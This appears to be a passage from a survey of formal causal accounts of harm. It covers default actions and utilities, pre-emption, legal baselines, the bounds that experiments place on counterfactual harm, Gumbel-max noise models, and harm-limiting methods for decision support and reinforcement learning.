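The aripiprazole model compared each patient on the drug with the same patient off it. That baseline is natural for a placebo-controlled trial, but in other cases the obvious comparison gives an answer that few people would accept. The philosopher Ben Bradley considered two problems with the comparative account especially serious: it treats a failure to help someone as harm, and it overlooks a harm when something else would have caused the same loss anyway.

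Richens and colleagues handle such cases by having the modeller choose a default action and, where necessary, the causal paths along which its effects count. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. They combine it with a more elaborate test of what caused the outcome.

### Failing to benefit

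Batman buys some golf clubs for Robin, then changes his mind and keeps them. Most people would say Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin, but on the simple comparison he has harmed him, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs.

Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action. Keeping them is then compared with itself, so the harm is zero. They contrast this with a shop assistant who fails to hand over clubs that a customer has already paid for. The default there is to hand them over, so keeping them does harm.

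Beckers and colleagues reach the same answer for Batman through the default utility. Robin has no reason to expect new clubs, so they set the default at his utility without them, and his utility doesn't fall below it. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, they argue that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The two tipping cases can have the same causal model and utilities and differ only in the default.

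In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, the philosopher Justin Klocksiem (2022) tries to solve the problem without a default by separating whether there is harm from who is responsible for it. On this view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't harm him, because Batman plays a passive part and breaks no obligation.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) reply in *Doing Harm* that critics mainly object to the claim that Batman's decision harmed Robin, and that Klocksiem still accepts this claim. They also argue that someone who does something that is a harm to another person thereby harms that person, just as someone who performs a kick kicks.

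They also object that Klocksiem has to count absences as harms. He must say that Batman's decision is harmful only because it leads to some further harm, and the only plausible candidate is an absence, such as Robin's not being happier. But if absences can be harms, people suffer harm whenever they miss a benefit, so even someone who receives $50 is harmed by not receiving $1,000.

This problem arises in causal models. In a model with a yes-or-no variable for giving Robin the clubs, keeping them is an event like any other, and its only alternative is giving them. If the variable were an amount of money, every gift except the largest would be worse for the recipient than some alternative. Without a default, the formal accounts would count keeping the clubs and giving any smaller amount as harms.

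### Pre-emption and actual causation

In Bradley's other example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had been alive, so on the simple comparison, the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military version in which a drone has to choose whether to bomb what may be a rebel camp, and it bombs a refugee camp by mistake. The rebels next door were about to kill everyone in the refugee camp, so the refugees would have died either way, but the drone still harmed them.

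Philosophers of causation know this problem from cases such as Suzy and Billy's rocks. They solve it by asking what would have happened if one event had been different while certain other facts stayed the same. Beckers and colleagues adapt a definition of actual causation by Halpern. In their version, X = x rather than X = x′ caused outcome o rather than outcome o′ if three conditions hold.

- AC1: X = x and o both happened.
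- AC2: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X to x′ while holding those variables at their actual values would have produced o′.
- AC3: if the cause consists of several variables, none of them is superfluous.

When the set in AC2 is empty, this is the "but-for" test: the outcome would not have happened but for the cause.

To apply the definition to Batman, the modeller needs separate variables for death by heart attack and death by cannonball. The cannonball didn't kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

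The definition of harm builds on this. Let u be the person's utility and d the default utility. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms the person if

- H1: u(o) < d, and
- H2: for some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

It *strictly* harms the person if, for the same alternative,

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing else held fixed.

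If the default is being alive, the heart attack strictly harmed Batman. H3 requires only that he would not have been worse off without the heart attack, and it holds because he would have been just as badly off. H2 is included because people sometimes can't reach the default. For example, surgery that offers only temporary relief leaves a patient short of good health, but it does no harm if no alternative would have been better.

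Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. The default action is not to steal. They exclude the causal path from Alice's theft to Eve's behaviour, so in the counterfactual Eve still doesn't steal the clubs, Bob keeps them, and the harm is 1.

The two accounts therefore use almost the same calculation here. But under AC2, holding fixed any set of variables that gives a better outcome is enough, while Richens and colleagues let the modeller decide whether to hold Eve's behaviour fixed.

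### Preventing something worse

That decision matters more when the alternative would have been worse. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In the first, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him just before Eve, a better thief, can take both. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. If we score Bob's possible outcomes in each story as 2, 1 and 0, the two causal models differ only in their labels.

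Bob would have been worse off without Alice in both stories, so neither counts as harm under the simple comparison. Many people would say that Alice the thief harmed Bob and that Alice the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues reach the same answers. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the first story, which gives a harm of 2 − 1 = 1, and count every path in the second, which gives a harm of 0. They argue for counting every path in the second story because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do.

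With a default of 2, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that Alice harmed Bob in both stories but strictly harmed him in neither. One could clear the shooter altogether by lowering the default in the second story to 1, arguing that a painless death was the best Bob could then expect. Both accounts can match the usual intuitions, but only if someone adjusts an input to fit the story.

### The car that hit a fence

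Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to self-driving cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had recommended that manufacturers, rather than drivers, be legally responsible when these cars crash. Under the standard that Beckers and colleagues describe, drivers need not pay attention. If the car needs the driver to take over, it gives 10 seconds' warning, then slows down and stops if nobody does.

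"A Causal Analysis of Harm" gives the example of an autonomous car on a motorway that detects a stationary car it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, could need 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, which injures him. Bob complains that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the car had alerted him.

| What the car does | What happens to Bob | Utility |
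| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Severe injury from hitting the stationary car | 0 |
| Steers into the fence | Milder injury | 0.5 |
| Alerts Bob | No injury, if Bob is right about his driving | 1 |

Suppose first that the manufacturer has limited the car to the first two options and that the default utility is 1, because Bob could expect to arrive uninjured.

1. H1 holds, because 0.5 is less than 1.
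2. H2 holds as well. The car never hit the stationary car, so we hold that fact fixed and change the decision from "fence" to "nothing". Bob then hits neither obstacle and is unhurt.
3. H3 fails. With nothing held fixed, a car that did nothing would have hit the stationary car, and Bob's utility would have been 0.

The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever this happens, the alternative would have done strict harm, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The second step relies on the car driving straight on and missing the obstacle, which could not happen on the road.

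If we add the option of alerting Bob and accept his claim about his skill, then steering into the fence rather than alerting him caused his injury, and he would have been better off with the alert. H3 now holds, and the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but their analysis does, as they say, make its source precise. It also exposes a weakness in the manufacturer's defence, which is that the car did no strict harm only because the manufacturer had removed the option of a late alert. One could avoid this by treating the design as the action and asking whether building a car without that option harmed Bob.

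Nobody can check Bob's claim directly, because the car never alerted him. On Wingårdh's (2026) view, such a claim may be neither true nor false. A causal model could instead give Bob a probability of success. Suppose he had a 30% chance of success and would otherwise have hit the stationary car. The fence was then the better choice on average, with a utility of 0.5 against 0.3 for alerting Bob. But if alerting Bob is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues still gives a harm of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

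Leaving out an option can also hide a harm completely. In an example from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. If the model includes only these two options, spraying one eye does not count as a harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by including the option of leaving Batman alone.

It isn't always clear which options to include, though. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. Whether the rescuer harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether such a rescue was possible.

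### The allergic patient and the drowning soldier

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can hide it. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor has taken the default action, so the measured harm is zero even though the drug clearly harmed the patient.

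Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval. They would compare against the guidelines only when judging negligence, and against no treatment when judging the drug. This answers the objection if people make clear which question they are asking.

Beckers and colleagues also complain that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, and they want a more principled way to choose. The table shows how much the result depends on this choice in the examples from Richens and colleagues, who use the last two to argue against Beckers and colleagues.

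| Example | Harm counting every path | Harm holding one other person's behaviour fixed | Which one Richens and colleagues use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice steals Bob's clubs before Eve can | 0 | 1 | Behaviour fixed |
| Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal $2 | 0 | 1 | Behaviour fixed |
| Alice shoots Bob to spare him torture | 0 | 1 | Every path |
| An officer doesn't rescue a drowning soldier | 0 | 1 | Every path |
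| Alice steals $50 from Bob and Eve repays him | 0 | 50 | Behaviour fixed |

The reasons they give in each case are based on what we intuitively want to know. Nothing in the models themselves distinguishes the first four rows.

In the table's officer example, two enemy sharpshooters are watching. If the officer tries to rescue the soldier, the first sharpshooter will shoot the soldier. If he doesn't, the second will. He doesn't try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him, so it seems wrong to say that he did harm. But AC2 allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. If the officer had then attempted a rescue, the second would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death.

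Richens and colleagues suggest that strict harm avoids such problems because it ignores facts held fixed. That seems to be a mistake, since H3 is added to H2 and does not replace it. The soldier would still have died if a rescue had been attempted, so H3 holds, and by the published definition the officer strictly harmed him. The same reasoning gives the right answer about the heart attack. A modeller who wants to count the heart attack as harmful but not the officer's conduct needs a further principle, perhaps one that distinguishes acting from failing to act.

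In another example, no facts are held fixed. Alice chooses not to give Bob her golf club. Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had had the club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the club, so the definition implies that Alice harmed him too. This happens because the default utility is set for Bob and applies to everyone who affects him, whereas the modeller can choose separate default actions for Alice and Eve.

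### Measuring the amount of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If an event caused outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

For each alternative, the harm is how far the person's outcome falls short of the better outcome, ignoring any part of the better outcome above the default. The total harm is the largest of these amounts.

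The repaid theft is a problem for this formula. Bob has $1. Alice uses his credit card to steal $50, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. Richens and colleagues hold that Alice harmed Bob by $50 and Eve benefited him by the same amount. But Bob ends up with $1, so if $1 is the default, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To get a harm of $50, the default would have to be at least $51, which Bob had no reason to expect. The modeller could instead measure Bob's position between the theft and the repayment, when he is $50 below the default, but would then have to choose when to measure.

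The two accounts differ most on the previous section's example, in which two treatments have the same survival rate but only the second kills anyone.

| Choice | Patients harmed, default action of no treatment | Patients harmed, default utility of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

The last column compares each patient who dies with the best alternative for that patient. On treatment 1, 20% die, and treatment 2 would have saved four in five of them, or 16% of all patients. On treatment 2, the drug kills 20%. Half of these would have died of the disease anyway, but the disease didn't kill them, so the definition counts them all. If nobody receives treatment, 50% die, and 92% of them would have survived on at least one of the treatments.

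The first column oddly implies that a hospital treating nobody would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues object to the second column because doctors would not normally call treatment 1 harmful when it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment. They accept that comparing with the best alternative makes sense for a doctor who knows in advance which treatment each patient needs. In this example no doctor knows this, so even the least harmful choice harms 16% of patients.

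The second column also depends on which treatments exist. Before anyone invented treatment 2, treatment 1 would have harmed nobody. The invention doesn't change treatment 1's effects on patients, but treatment 1 now harms those whom treatment 2 would have saved.

### Philosophers who defend, replace or abandon the concept

Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna and Klocksiem defend the comparative account. Alastair Norcross takes a position between these, holding that an act is only better or worse than particular alternatives and never harmful in itself. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against Norcross.

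Richens and colleagues are close to Norcross in practice. They consider the question "Was this action harmful?" ambiguous until someone names a baseline, just as a treatment can be effective only in comparison with something else. Carlson argues that the comparative account can't explain why harm should matter to what people choose or what morality requires, and that treating harm as relative to a contrast doesn't solve this problem. His objection has some force for safety rules, because if an action harms someone relative to one baseline and benefits them relative to another, neither fact counts against the action until somebody justifies the baseline.

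Other philosophers build the baseline into the definition, as Daniel Immerman does in his "worse than nothing" account. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this account fails when an agent does several things at once. A robot that drops a patient while announcing the time leaves the patient worse off than if it had done nothing at all, but the announcement does no harm. This problem would arise constantly for an AI system that runs many processes in parallel.

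*What it means for an event to harm* uses a historical baseline instead of a counterfactual one. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* limits the comparison to alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises. This would help with pre-emption, but someone has to identify the question. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg reject both the comparative account and its causal rival, and analyse harm as a negative influence on wellbeing. The comparative account is still the usual starting point.

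### How courts choose a baseline

Courts have to compare outcomes even though philosophers disagree about how to do it, and they take much of the baseline from legal duties. In a negligence case, a court typically asks what the defendant had a duty to do, and then applies the but-for test, which asks whether the claimant would have escaped injury if the defendant had done it. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, the action the duty required is the default action, and the but-for test compares its outcome with what actually happened.

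Two medical examples from the literature show how the measured harm depends on the default action. In the first, guidelines require treatment 1, so that is the default, but the doctor gives the patient nothing and the patient dies. Treatment 1 would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm is 0.6. In the second, a passing stranger with no duty to the patient doesn't treat them. The default is no treatment, so the harm is zero.

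Courts usually turn such probabilities into a yes or a no. An English civil court generally asks whether the patient would more likely than not have survived with treatment, so a 60% chance would show that the doctor's failure caused the death. If the treatment saved only 40% of patients, the harm would be 0.4 by the formula, but the claim would usually fail. Courts also make exceptions to the but-for test. When two people separately start fires and either fire alone would have destroyed a house, a court may hold both responsible, although neither fire passes the test.

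Duties don't always determine the comparison, particularly for new technology. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. The software misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have done. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. If someone brought a case, a court could settle the dispute by deciding what the hospital owed the patient.

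### When a machine has to choose

Both formal accounts leave the choice of default to the user, and both groups of researchers call this a strength. Richens and colleagues compare it to choosing the control group in a drug trial, which the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule because they think reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for example when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain.

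This flexibility helps a person investigating an incident, who can explain which comparison they mean, but it is a serious gap in a rule that a machine must apply by itself. Every action has zero harm relative to itself, so an agent that can choose its own default action can make any action count as harmless. An agent that can set the default utility to the lowest possible value can do the same, because H1 then never holds.

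Even an agent that wasn't trying to cheat would lack the information people use to choose a default. In the case of the allergic patient, Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default because the wording of the question suggests it. Software deciding what to prescribe has no such question to guide its choice.

Richens and colleagues reject using one default action for every case. In the hospital example, if the default were no treatment, software could withhold a cure and this would not count as harm. If the default were to follow the guidelines, a treatment that the guidelines recommend could never count as harmful. Taking the highest harm over all possible defaults would avoid the need to choose one, but Richens and colleagues say that this gives the wrong answer in every example they examine.

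A ban on strict harm has a different problem, which is that sometimes every option violates it. Beckers and colleagues describe a parent who can save either of two children but not both. Whichever child the parent saves, we can hold that child's survival fixed and suppose the parent had saved the other, so that both children live. If that outcome is the default, either choice does strict harm to the parent. A machine under such a ban would need a second rule for choosing between forbidden actions.

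Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an event did harm is computationally intractable in general, because a program may have to try every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed. They expect this to matter little because they think practical models of harm will be small. The car example has only a few variables, but even Richens and colleagues' simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

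Inputs are easier to choose where people have already written down what they expect, as in clinical guidelines or traffic law. A regulator could specify the default and the list of options for each type of decision before the machine makes any. For Bob's car, the regulator would have to decide whether the options include an alert with only 8 seconds to spare. The manufacturer should probably not make that decision alone, since leaving the alert out allows it to say that the car did no strict harm.

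## What experiments can and cannot say about counterfactual harm

If everyone agrees on the baseline and on whose utility counts, the harm a treatment does is a definite quantity, but even a perfect randomised trial usually can't measure it.

A large enough trial shows how many patients survive with and without the treatment, but harm depends on comparing both outcomes for the same patient, which the trial never shows. Bareinboim and colleagues ask how many patients who died untreated would have been saved by the treatment. No conceivable experiment could find out directly, because nobody can revive these patients and treat them. With a recurring illness, a doctor can try both options on one patient at different times, but has to assume that the patient hasn't changed in between.

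### How much harm a trial leaves possible

In the earlier example of two treatments, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either treatment. Let h be the share of patients a treatment harms, meaning those who would live without it and die with it. Given h, the survival rates determine the sizes of the other three groups.

| | Dies with treatment | Lives with treatment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
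| Lives without treatment | h | 50% − h | 50% |
| Dies without treatment | 20% − h | 30% + h | 50% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

No group can have a negative size, so h lies between 0 and 20%, and every value in that range fits the trial perfectly. At one end, the treatment saves 30% of patients and kills nobody. At the other, it saves 50% and kills 20%. This is the general rule given earlier for Bellot and colleagues' medical example. With s₀ for the survival rate without treatment and s₁ for the rate with it,

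max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ h ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, apply these limits to a hypothetical choice between tuberculosis treatments.

A trial with a million patients would give this same range for both treatments, although only treatment 2 harms anyone in the model Richens and colleagues use.

The range is wide enough to change decisions. Earlier, with h at 10%, an agent with harm aversion λ withheld treatment 2 when λ was above 3. If h were 20%, the agent would withhold it when λ was above 1.5, and if h were zero, the agent would never withhold it.

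When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm in the agent's objective. The agent will then never choose a treatment over the baseline if its ratio of harm to benefit is worse than λ allows. But both treatments now score 0.8 − 0.2λ, so the agent loses the preference for treatment 1 that the example was meant to show. With λ above 1.5, it would withhold both treatments, including treatment 1, which harms nobody.

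For a patient who died on one of these treatments, the chance that they would have lived without it can be anything from 0 to 1, as in the coin example. Other survival rates can narrow this range. If 90% of patients survived without treatment and 30% survived with it, at least six in seven of those who died on the treatment would have lived without it.

### Why further experiments do not settle it

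Bareinboim and colleagues proved that even the results of every possible experiment almost never determine all of a system's counterfactuals, so running more kinds of experiment rarely helps. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes this limit as the upper step of a hierarchy in which observations don't generally determine the effects of interventions, and the effects of interventions don't generally determine counterfactuals.

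This theorem does not establish whether harm is one of the counterfactuals that experiments leave undetermined. Ibeling and Icard show that experiments determine closely related quantities, such as the probability that a treatment was necessary for an outcome, only in a set of models that is negligible in a precise topological sense.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows exactly when experiments can determine the share of people harmed by a treatment, for yes-or-no outcomes. Within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options, treatment or no treatment, must always lead to the same outcome. For example, if every untreated patient dies, the treatment can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived.

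### Learning more about each patient

Kallus's condition also suggests that researchers can narrow the range by recording more about people before treating them. They can then calculate the limits separately for each kind of patient and average them. Suppose doctors had a test for what Richens and colleagues call robustness, the ability to survive the disease untreated. The table applies Kallus's formula to the Richens model.

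| Test for robustness | Share harmed by treatment 1 | Share harmed by treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0–7% | 5–15% |
| Always right | 0% | 10% |

With the imperfect test, 90% of patients who test as robust survive untreated, but only 80% survive on treatment 2. The treatment therefore harms between 10% and 20% of them. Among the other patients, 10% survive untreated and 80% survive on the treatment, so it harms at most 10% of them. The two groups are equally large, so the treatment harms between 5% and 15% of all patients.

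This method needs no assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. In a randomised trial, the limits remain valid even if the statistical model linking patients' characteristics to their outcomes is wrong, although they may be wider than necessary. With ordinary hospital records, researchers must also assume that the records include everything that influences both treatment choice and outcome.

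Kallus tried the method on data from a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency, or counselling from a private firm. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without personal characteristics, the data were consistent with this move harming nobody. When Kallus included the characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would stay unemployed because of the move. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The characteristics predicted employment rather poorly, though, so they narrowed the ranges for the share harmed only a little.

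A lower limit above zero always comes from groups who do worse on average under the new option, such as the patients who tested as robust. A hospital that knew about these patients could withhold treatment 2 from them. Kallus proves that if each group gets the option with the better average result for that group, the data are always consistent with nobody being harmed. So any harm that a trial can prove would also show up in a comparison of averages. The rest occurs within groups that the recorded characteristics can't divide further.

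### Assuming that the outcomes go together

Researchers often narrow the range further with an assumption. The strongest common one is monotonicity, which means that an option with better average results never makes anyone worse off. In the example, monotonicity reduces h to zero for both treatments, so anyone who uses it to measure harm has assumed the answer in advance.

Monotonicity is more useful for measuring benefit. It implies that exactly 37.5% of the patients who survive on a treatment would have died without it. If we don't assume monotonicity, this share could be anything from 37.5% to 62.5%.

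A milder assumption is that people who would survive untreated are at least as likely as others to survive on the treatment. If survival with and without treatment were unrelated, the treatment would harm 50% × 20% = 10% of patients, so under this assumption h is at most 10%. If c is the correlation between the two outcomes, then h = 10% − 20% × c. Here c can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and h is zero when c is 0.5.

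A positive correlation is often a plausible assumption, because stronger patients tend to do better on any treatment. But a treatment can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the disease, as with the allergy to treatment 2. The assumption mattered in the two analyses of antipsychotic trials described earlier, which reached opposite conclusions with and without it.

Data can refute these assumptions but not confirm them. If any group of patients does worse on the treatment on average, monotonicity is false. The robustness test would reveal this for treatment 2, but a trial without the test would show no sign of it. Similarly, a lower limit on harm above 10% would rule out a positive correlation. Without such evidence, the data still fit models in which the assumption fails.

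Knowledge from outside the trial can help. A pharmacologist may know that a drug has no way of killing anyone, which is a better reason to believe in monotonicity than any survival rate. A post-mortem may show that an allergic reaction killed a patient, but not whether the disease would have done so anyway.

### Noise models for more than two outcomes

Patients can also recover partly or develop complications, and agents often move between hundreds of possible states. Sawant and Stensrud point out that with more than two outcomes, the limits are often too wide to show whether a treatment does more harm than good. Many researchers therefore choose a complete noise model, which gives a definite probability for every counterfactual.

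Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much depends on that choice. Their example has two actions and four unnamed outcomes. For a medical version, suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild illness | 25% | 0% |
| Disability | 25% | 25% |
| Death | 30% | 25% |
| Full recovery | 20% | 50% |

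Suppose a patient took drug A and became disabled, and we want to know what would have happened on drug B. In one simple noise model, each patient gets a randomly drawn number between 0 and 1. For each drug, the interval is divided into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the outcomes, and the patient's outcome is the one whose segment contains the number. Since the patient became disabled on drug A, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the segments in the table's order, that range falls in drug B's segment for death. If death and full recovery swap places, it falls in drug B's segment for full recovery.

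Whether drug A saved this patient's life or deprived them of their health therefore depends on the order in which the modeller lists the outcomes, and no experiment could show which order is right.

Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unreasonable, because death is less likely on drug B than on drug A while disability is equally likely. They propose a condition, "counterfactual stability", that rules it out. Under this condition, a new action can change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. Switching from drug A to drug B leaves the probability of disability unchanged, multiplies the probability of death by 0.83 and multiplies the probability of full recovery by 2.5. A patient disabled on drug A could therefore have recovered fully on drug B but could not have died.

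The Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each outcome j a score,

log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is random noise from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps noise values that fit what happened, replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, and finds the highest score again. For the disabled patient, this gives a 77% chance of disability on drug B and a 23% chance of full recovery.

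The model is stable and can also reproduce any set of probabilities for a finite list of outcomes, so researchers can add it to a predictive model they have already trained. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model with both properties when there are more than two outcomes. They also acknowledged that data can't distinguish the model from other noise models that make the same predictions.

But stability is a questionable assumption for measuring harm. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. If Richens and colleagues had used Gumbel-max noise for treatment 2, they would have found that the treatment harms nobody, rather than 10% of patients.

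Oberst and Sontag instead aimed to use counterfactuals to find mistakes in a learned treatment policy. They simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 cases treated by a nearly optimal policy. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, but it was much worse.

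The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic. They implied that about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. These cases were still worth having a doctor review. In one of them, the estimate was wrong, and a doctor with the full medical record could have seen that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

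### Counterfactual text

The same problem arises for language models, even though their developers can know every probability exactly. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next word or part of a word and sampling from them. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. use Gumbel-max noise to work out what a model would have written in response to a different prompt.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for the simpler method of running the model again on the new prompt. Beckers treats each word as irreducibly random, so there is no hidden noise to carry over from the first run. On this view, the first output is no evidence of what the model would have written with another prompt.

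For example, suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time with its old instructions and 80% of the time with new ones. With Gumbel-max noise, every user who got a correct answer before would still get one, so the change harms nobody. With Beckers's method, the answers under the two sets of instructions are independent, so 10% of users would get a wrong answer instead of a correct one. Both methods give the same value for every probability that could be measured by running the chatbot.

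A developer could replay a conversation with a new prompt and the same random numbers. But the result would depend on details such as the order in which the code lists possible words, and an engineer could change these without changing the probability of any answer.

Beckers doesn't reject Gumbel-max noise for every purpose. Gumbel-max noise favours counterfactual outputs close to the actual one, which lets researchers compare several models with fewer samples. But this tendency hinders people trying to explain an output, who often look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

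### Limiting the harm from a shortlist of answers

Some methods use assumptions like these to keep harm below a chosen limit. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that helps an expert classify images by giving them a shortlist of labels they must choose from. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they sometimes leave out the correct label. An expert who would have been right without help is then certain to be wrong.

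Straitouri and colleagues define harm as the share of cases in which the expert would be right alone but wrong with the shortlist. They estimate this share before anyone uses the system, using answers that experts gave on their own. The estimate requires one of two assumptions about shortlists that contain the correct label.

- Counterfactual monotonicity: shortening such a list never turns an expert's correct answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the expert was right alone and the list omits the correct label, which researchers can count. No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns the same expert judging the same image under two conditions.
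- Interventional monotonicity: shortening such a list never lowers the probability of a correct answer. Researchers can check this by giving people lists of different lengths. But harm could then be higher than the count by up to the share of cases in which the expert was wrong alone and the list includes the correct label.

Under the first assumption, the method uses a sample of n cases to set how short the lists can be. If k of those cases count as harm, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must be no more than the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, for example, at most nine can count as harm.

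The researchers used 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had worked with shortlists. They set harm limits of 1% and 5% and repeated each test with 50 random divisions of the data. The method usually kept the calculated harm below the limit, but it was often stricter than necessary. Every system that left out any labels did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit.

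These results test the statistical part of the method but not the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity, because the main experiments also used that assumption to calculate the harm. If the assumption fails, the guarantee still limits the harm from omitted labels, since an expert can't choose a label that isn't on the list. It doesn't cover harm to people the list misleads in other ways, perhaps by drawing their attention to a wrong label they would otherwise have ignored.

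The testable assumption gives a much weaker guarantee. On the most distorted images in the main results, simulated experts working alone were right 77.1% of the time and wrong 22.9% of the time. The best classifier's first choice was right 84.6% of the time, and every shortlist includes that choice, so at most 15.4% of lists omit the correct label. The upper limit on harm is therefore at least 7.5%, the difference between 22.9% and 15.4%, for any length of list. The method could not guarantee that harm stays within 5%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the lower and upper limits is often large.

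Both guarantees are also averages over all cases, so a system could stay within its limit and still do most of its harm to one group of people.

### Penalising harm in a series of treatments

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents that make a series of decisions. In its introductory example, four patients each need two stages of treatment, and each stage can be surgery or medication. Using surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm.

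In that example, the outcomes of both options are known. To estimate harm from real records, the method has to assume how they are related. It treats a patient's outcomes under the chosen action and a reference action as normally distributed, with a correlation ρ that the researcher supplies. The probability of harm is then

Φ((r₀ − r₁)/σ), where σ² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁.

Here r₀ and r₁ are the average outcomes under the reference action and the chosen one, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of those outcomes, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. We can estimate the averages and standard deviations from data, but not ρ.

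Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 point on average, and both standard deviations are 2. The probability of harm is 40% if ρ = −1, 36% if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5, and 13% if ρ = 0.9, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

The method subtracts a multiple of this probability from each recorded outcome and then trains a policy on the adjusted data with a standard algorithm. The researchers tried it on simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. The table shows their results with a penalty weight of 5.

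| Policy | Average outcome | Rate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Trained with a penalty, ρ = 0 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Trained with a penalty, ρ = 0.5 | 5.085 | 10.9% |
| Trained with a penalty, ρ = 1 | 5.246 | 11.3% |

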